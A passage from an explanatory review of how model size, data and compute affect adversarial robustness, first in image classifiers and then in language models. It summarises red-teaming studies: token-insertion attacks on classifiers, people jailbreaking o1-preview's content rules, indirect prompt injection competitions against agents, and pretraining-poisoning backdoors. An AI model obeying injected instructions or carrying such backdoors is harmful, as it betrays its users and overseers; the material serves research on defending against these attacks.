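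The formula predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images not used in the fit, so it is reliable near the range of the experiments. The plateau lies far outside that range. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, leaves a loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and puts the plateau at about 87%. Both estimates extend the straight line between loss and accuracy well beyond any observed accuracy. They also assume the same family of networks and training method, so a better method could change the exponents and the compute required.

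### Images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then investigated why robust accuracy would level off below 100%. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images.

On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images it got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

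Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle, such as a horse that looks like a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

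No classifier, however large, can be expected to recover a label that the image no longer supports. Excluding the 727 such invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network therefore still trails people by about 17 points on images that people can read.

The match between 90.46% and the plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool people. The raters' accuracy was also 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they misjudged 11% to 15% of the clean ones, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or a relative drop. That is about 300 to 400 images, so 3 or 4 of the 10 points missing from human performance may not be due to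 the attack.

The number of invalid images may also rise as networks improve, even if the limit stays fixed at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding that people are more easily fooled by images made to fool robust networks. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool a brittle network, but to fool a robust one, an attacker has to change what the image appears to show.

### How much comes from size alone

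The formula for CIFAR-10 adds the effects of size and data, so it directly estimates what size contributes when the data stays the same. Increasing size about 50-fold, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, adds about 7 points of robust accuracy. Data gives a similar gain from a smaller proportional increase, with about 8 points added by going 20-fold from 5 million to 100 million images. The true gain from size may be larger for big datasets, because Bartoldson and colleagues left small networks trained on many high-quality images out of the fit after finding that they did worse than the formula predicts.

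The larger network also needs about 50 times as much computation to train on the same images. If total computation is fixed, a larger network sees fewer images, and beyond some point it becomes less robust. The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 70.69%, for a network with 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, so the best size is not sharply defined.

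Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison on ImageNet. They trained several sizes of vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. To save compute, they did most of the training on small versions of the images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with three-step attacks. Without these savings, their largest run would have needed about 20 times as much compute.

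The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. ImageNet-1K is the usual subset of 1.28 million images, and ImageNet-21K has about 13 million. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion.

| Network | Largest training set | Images processed | Operations (10¹⁹) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet-1K | 0.3 billion | 0.5 | 52.5% |
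| Large | ImageNet-1K | 0.3 billion | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet-1K | 0.3 billion | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 0.3 billion | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K, replacing the Base network with the Huge one added 2.4 points and took 11 times as much computation. Training the Huge network on DataComp-1B instead, and for longer, added 13.3 points and took about seven times as much computation. More varied images help even without longer training. The Large network gained 1.4 points from moving to ImageNet-21K while processing the same number of images.

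Size and data also reinforce each other. The Huge network was only 0.2 points better than the Large one on ImageNet-1K, but 2.2 points better on ImageNet-21K. The formula for CIFAR-10 has no term for this interaction, so it may understate the value of size when data is plentiful.

A still larger network, with 1.013 billion parameters, set the record of 71.0%. The Huge network, less than two-thirds as large, reached 69.8% on the same web images and under the same standard set of attacks, so the last increase in size added 1.2 points.

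Both networks also resisted changes they were not trained against. When changes were limited to a Euclidean distance of 2, a measure closer to the one the law uses, the billion-parameter network had a robust accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained only against per-pixel changes.

### Smooth networks that fail on new images

All these networks learn robustness from attacked images, and nothing in their design keeps them smooth. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studied networks that are smooth by construction. No layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever its weights. The gap between an image's two highest scores therefore gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter its predicted class. Certified robust accuracy is the share of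 images that the network classifies correctly with this guarantee out to a given distance.

These networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly when trained for 3,000 passes through the data without the usual random cropping and flipping of images. A fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for changes of length 1, but it did far worse on test images for changes of every length. In a separate experiment, one of the best of these smooth networks had a certified test accuracy of 61.7% for changes of length only 0.14.

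Such a network has a small Lipschitz constant and fits its training data closely, as the law requires, but it is not robust on new images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is "not the current bottleneck". They add that much larger datasets would probably require larger networks.

Their result is consistent with the law, which requires relatively few parameters here. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the full range, so a typical image has a length of about 14 once the average is subtracted. A Lipschitz constant of 1 in pixel units is therefore about 14 in the law's units, where a typical input has length 1. Setting √(nd/p) to 14 gives about 800,000 parameters, even if every pixel value counts as a dimension.

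To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained smooth networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 points. More computation with the same data helped much less, and the gains soon diminished. With long training, fully connected and convolutional networks performed about equally well, although convolutional networks are much better at ordinary image classification.

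Robustness needs more data partly because some of the most useful information in an image is faint. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 perpendicular components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The components after the first 512 account for only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only those components classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network can't rely on them.

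The strong components are harder to learn from. The first 16 hold about 72% of the variance. Using only these, a smooth network reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images, but an ordinary network reached only about 43% accuracy on test images. When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 components with the faint ones and left out those in between, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%.

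They also proved that a shortage of data alone can prevent robustness. Their construction resembles the one by Li and colleagues, with one faint coordinate that reveals the label and an arbitrary table that links the label to the other coordinates. For 50,000 examples, the proof uses 23 coordinates. The table then has about 4.2 million entries, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

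### More data and the law

In practice, training a network of fixed size on more images makes it more robust, but the law seems to imply the opposite. The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, nd, grows in proportion to the number of examples, so more images should make a smooth fit harder.

The highest neighbour-based estimate of CIFAR-10's effective dimension was 26. Prach and Lampert's figures suggest that the dimension relevant to isoperimetry is no higher. If 16 components hold 72% of the variance, the largest holds at least 4.5%, and for a Gaussian distribution with these variances, the ratio that replaces d in the law is at most 22. If d is 26, nd is 130 million for 5 million images and 2.6 billion for 100 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network has 316 million parameters, which is more than the first figure but far less than the second. Yet by their formula, training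 it on the larger dataset makes it about 8 points more robust.

The mismatch is greater for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that a robust model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy with a tenth to a hundredth of that number. This doesn't refute the estimate, because Bubeck and Sellke didn't specify a level of robust accuracy. But Wang and colleagues trained their network on about 1.3 billion images. For that many images, the same calculation gives 900 billion to 9 trillion parameters with effective dimensions of 700 to 7,000, and 56 billion even with an effective dimension of 43.

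The likely explanation is that these networks do not fit their training data below the noise level, so the law places no limit on them. In the scaling experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, a network trains on nearly every image only once, and no model can have an expected squared error below the noise level on data it has not yet trained on. To get below that level on the training set, the network would have to memorize the random error in each label after one exposure and retain it through thousands of later updates. The network of Wang and colleagues trained on each web image about four times on average, but it has only 0.8 parameters per image, which gives it little capacity to memorize noise. This explanation is inferred from how the networks were trained, because the experiments did not measure the noise level.

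A network trained on only the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images passes over them many times and can memorize their errors. Early stopping or a much larger dataset can prevent this.

The same mathematics also predicts that more data should help. Bubeck and Sellke's generalization bound limits how much worse a smooth network can do on new images than on its training images, and this limit shrinks as the number of training images grows. Going from 5 million to 100 million images lowers it by a factor of about 4.5. More data thus makes it harder for a smooth network to memorize noise, and what it does learn is more likely to hold for new images.

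Larger networks are more robust when data is plentiful. Under the law, networks need to be large because memorizing errors takes up parameters, but this hardly applies to a network trained on each image only once. A more plausible explanation is that the robust rule is complicated. A network that cannot use faint signals has to recognize objects from their larger features, and it may need more examples to learn that rule and more parameters to express it.

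## Language models

The law probably does not cover image networks that train on each picture only once, and language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. It learns to do this in pretraining, on billions or trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks.

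### Small changes to text

To apply the law to text, one first has to choose a distance between texts, because tokens can't change by small amounts the way pixel brightness can.

One option is to count the tokens that differ. Suppose a text has m tokens and, unrealistically, that they are statistically independent. If changing one token changes a classifier's score by at most L, the score rarely strays from its average by much more than L√m. This fact can replace isoperimetry in the law's counting argument, which then gives

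L ≥ √(n/(mp))

up to constants and logarithms. If a text has a score of +1, its label can therefore be guaranteed to survive at most about √(mp/n) changed tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with one parameter per training example, that is about 32 tokens. Many attacks change fewer than that, so this version of the law doesn't rule out a small model that resists them.

Another option is to measure the Euclidean distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. The 32B model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses 5,120 numbers per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens has d = 5.12 million. But tokens occupy isolated points in this space, and a steep slope between those points may do no harm because someone who can only type text cannot reach them.

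The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit depends heavily on how distance between texts is measured. For 20,000 training texts of 1,000 tokens each, a smooth fit takes about 20 million parameters if distance is measured in changed tokens, and about 102 billion if every number in the embeddings counts as a dimension.

Another difficulty is that self-attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant in general, as von Berg and colleagues point out. They suggest that class stability, the average distance to the decision boundary, suits such models better, but this measure also needs a distance between texts. The version of the law for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, gives a bound on L that is inversely proportional to the number of possible labels. This weakens the bound for language models,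 whose labels are the whole vocabulary, which has 250,624 tokens in most of the K2-Horizon models.

### Tokens per parameter

Even with a suitable distance, the law applies only to a model that fits its training data below the noise level. Text has plenty of noise because most sentences could continue in several ways. The noise level is the best possible predictor's average uncertainty about the next token. To get below it, a model has to memorize which continuation occurred.

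Each token in the training text is one example, and large language models have far fewer parameters than examples. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Among models from 2026, the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

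These ratios can be compared with a measurement of how much a language model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision of each parameter barely raised it. The last column of the table divides each model's total capacity, at this rate, by the amount of training text.

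| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 25 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 18 trillion | 1,290 | 0.003 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 34.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 630 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 0.17 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Counting only those 49 billion gives 673 training tokens per parameter, but all 1.6 trillion can store information.

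A language model's capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is small compared with the randomness of its training text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on recent text, and estimates that no model could go below 0.317. At roughly four bytes per token, that floor is about 1.8 bits of randomness per token. Memorizing all of that randomness would take about half a parameter per token, so a model could bring its training loss close to zero only with about two tokens per parameter or fewer. The models in the table have between 21 and 1,290.

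By these figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store at most about a tenth of the randomness in its training text, even if it used all its parameters for this. The other models could store less. For pretraining, this contradicts Von Berg and colleagues' statement that language models work "deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime", with enough capacity for a training loss near zero.

Counting whole sequences as examples doesn't change the conclusion, though it makes the models look overparameterized. The 32B K2-Horizon model trained on about 2.7 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it has 13 parameters per sequence, but it must predict all 8,192 tokens to fit one sequence.

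A model that had fitted the noise would also have a clearly lower loss on its training text than on new text. Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how well the loss can distinguish the two, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. At 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the loss on an average passage is no use for telling whether the model was trained on it. Passages that appear many times in the training data are an exception, because a model can memorize them word for word. For pretraining as a whole, the law gives no reason to think that a language model is brittle because it is too small.

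### Classifiers made from language models

Fine-tuning is closer to the law's setting because the datasets are much smaller. Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier for three passes over 20,000 examples. The ten Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, or 380 to 580,000 per example. Even the smallest could memorize 20,000 labels, though three passes with small steps may leave many wrong labels unfitted.

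They used six classification tasks:

- two standard ones, recognizing spam and deciding whether a film review is positive
- two based on human judgements of which answers are more helpful or more harmless
- two artificial ones, checking whether two passwords match and whether the first word of a text is longer than the second

Small models can do several of these tasks well, so researchers can compare robustness across three orders of magnitude in model size. In spam detection, the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest at least 99%. Howe and colleagues then ran automated attacks that could add 10 or 25 tokens to a text. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassified after the attack.

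The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Spam detection showed no reliable trend, and going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On comparing word lengths, size didn't help, although the largest model was better at the task itself.

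The Qwen2.5 classifiers, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, differed less from one another. Size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness. Howe and colleagues suspect that the smaller differences come partly from Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset and partly from the narrower range of sizes.

A general shortage of parameters would not easily explain these results. Every Pythia task used the same models and the same number of examples, so each model had the same number of parameters per example on every task. If a shortage of parameters were the cause, larger models should have been more robust on all the tasks, unless the smallest models were already large enough for some of them. Another possible explanation is that pretraining gives larger models a better grasp of language, which helps them judge a film review but not compare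 the lengths of two words.

Howe and colleagues also tested question-answering versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests that the models should refuse. Robustness increased steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this trend to larger models learning more from the safety training that the models had already been through.

### Size in later studies

Research from 2026 also finds that larger models are more robust to superficial changes in their input, though the benefit of size depends on the kind of change. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) measured how much an unusual split reduces performance. On multilingual mathematical reasoning, the relative loss was 14.65% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 10.84% for one with 14 billion, with most of the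 improvement coming by 8 billion. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) studied models that find documents matching a query. Size helped reliably against surface changes to the wording but less reliably against reordering and paraphrase. Deliberate attacks also tended to succeed less often on larger models, and on one dataset the success rate fell from 25.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% at 8 billion.

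Some benefits of size appear only once a model can do the task. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on prompts that contained worked examples, some of them mislabeled. Robustness generally rose with capacity, but models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost no robustness. There were also exceptions among capable models, such as a 3B model that was slightly more robust than a 7B one.

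Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, did not become steadily more robust with size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models trained on the same 26 million comparisons. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion, and one type of attack became more successful as size increased.

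Larger models take more computation to attack, which can look like robustness. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced the attacker's return per unit of computation by a factor of 19.7 for one attack, but only 2.6 for another. Part of this reduction occurs because larger models take more computation to run.

Comparisons between models from different developers show an even weaker link, although they mostly rank models by capability because developers often don't publish sizes. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed the interactions of ten models working as agents. More capable models lost slightly less performance on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its smaller sibling DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on the capability index, but their relative losses on one benchmark differed more than tenfold. In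 an earlier public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, despite being about ten times as large.

Developers' safeguards account for much of the variation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition with 13 models, in which robustness depended more on model family and training method than on capability. Size can even be a disadvantage. Hu, Hu and colleagues found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned training data, although in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), fine-tuning removed more of the poisoning's effect from larger models.

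### Adversarial training and the attacker's budget

Size has a clearer effect when developers train models to resist attacks. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the resulting texts with their correct labels to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

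Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation, and larger models needed more computation in total than small ones. Where a large model started out more robust, it kept that advantage during training but did not increase it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the Pythia spam data to estimate how much computation it takes to defend models of different sizes well enough that attacks succeed less than 10% of the time. The computation required grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, with estimates from 0.55 to 0.66 depending on which size the fit left out. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence. Pretraining it on the same text takes about ten times as much, so the defence takes up a smaller share of the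 total. This result depends on training against a strong attack. With a weaker one, no model reached the target.

Robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against attack text added at the end of the input, then tested them with attack text inserted elsewhere. When the text was inserted 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was inserted at the start, no model was reliably robust.

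Attackers can also use more computation, and their success rates rose smoothly as they did, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender uses more for adversarial training. At every model size tested, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled what the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling their computation.

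The attacker's advantage became smaller as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but that point lies outside the range they tested. The defender also did worse against attacks that the training had not included. On the other hand, they tested only one defence, and a developer can combine several.

Larger models learn more from adversarial training, possibly because, as with images, they are better at learning a complicated rule. The law of robustness does not explain this advantage, since the attacked texts have correct labels.

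### More computation for each answer

A developer can also make a model compute for longer before it answers, without adding parameters. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks and without giving the models information about the attacks. They note that larger pretraining runs alone had brought little if any improvement in robustness.

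More computation usually made attacks less successful on tasks with one clearly correct response, such as arithmetic, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The same happened when a model had to answer a question from a web page that contained misleading instructions. In some arithmetic tests, though, a little extra computation helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needed it to follow the attacker's more complicated demands.

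Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tested each level with the 80 prompts from the other four.

| Level of computation | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
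| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Going from the lowest level to the highest doubled the number of attempts, but people still succeeded at every level. The three middle levels were about equally hard to attack directly, and the top three were almost equally resistant to prompts from elsewhere.

Extra computation helps a model apply clear rules, but it helped little when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, an automated attacker tried to obtain information that could be misused, and it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the model computed. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the test's grading and the model's rules, since much of the information also had legitimate uses.

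They also tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. Its accuracy rose when it used more computation, but this test is easier than the ones used for image classifiers, where the attacker alters images to fool the model being tested.

Later work found similar gains in smaller open models. But *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gains depend on keeping the intermediate steps hidden, because longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when an attacker had access to those steps.

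*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at inference time helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. It also found that differences in model size do not explain this pattern.
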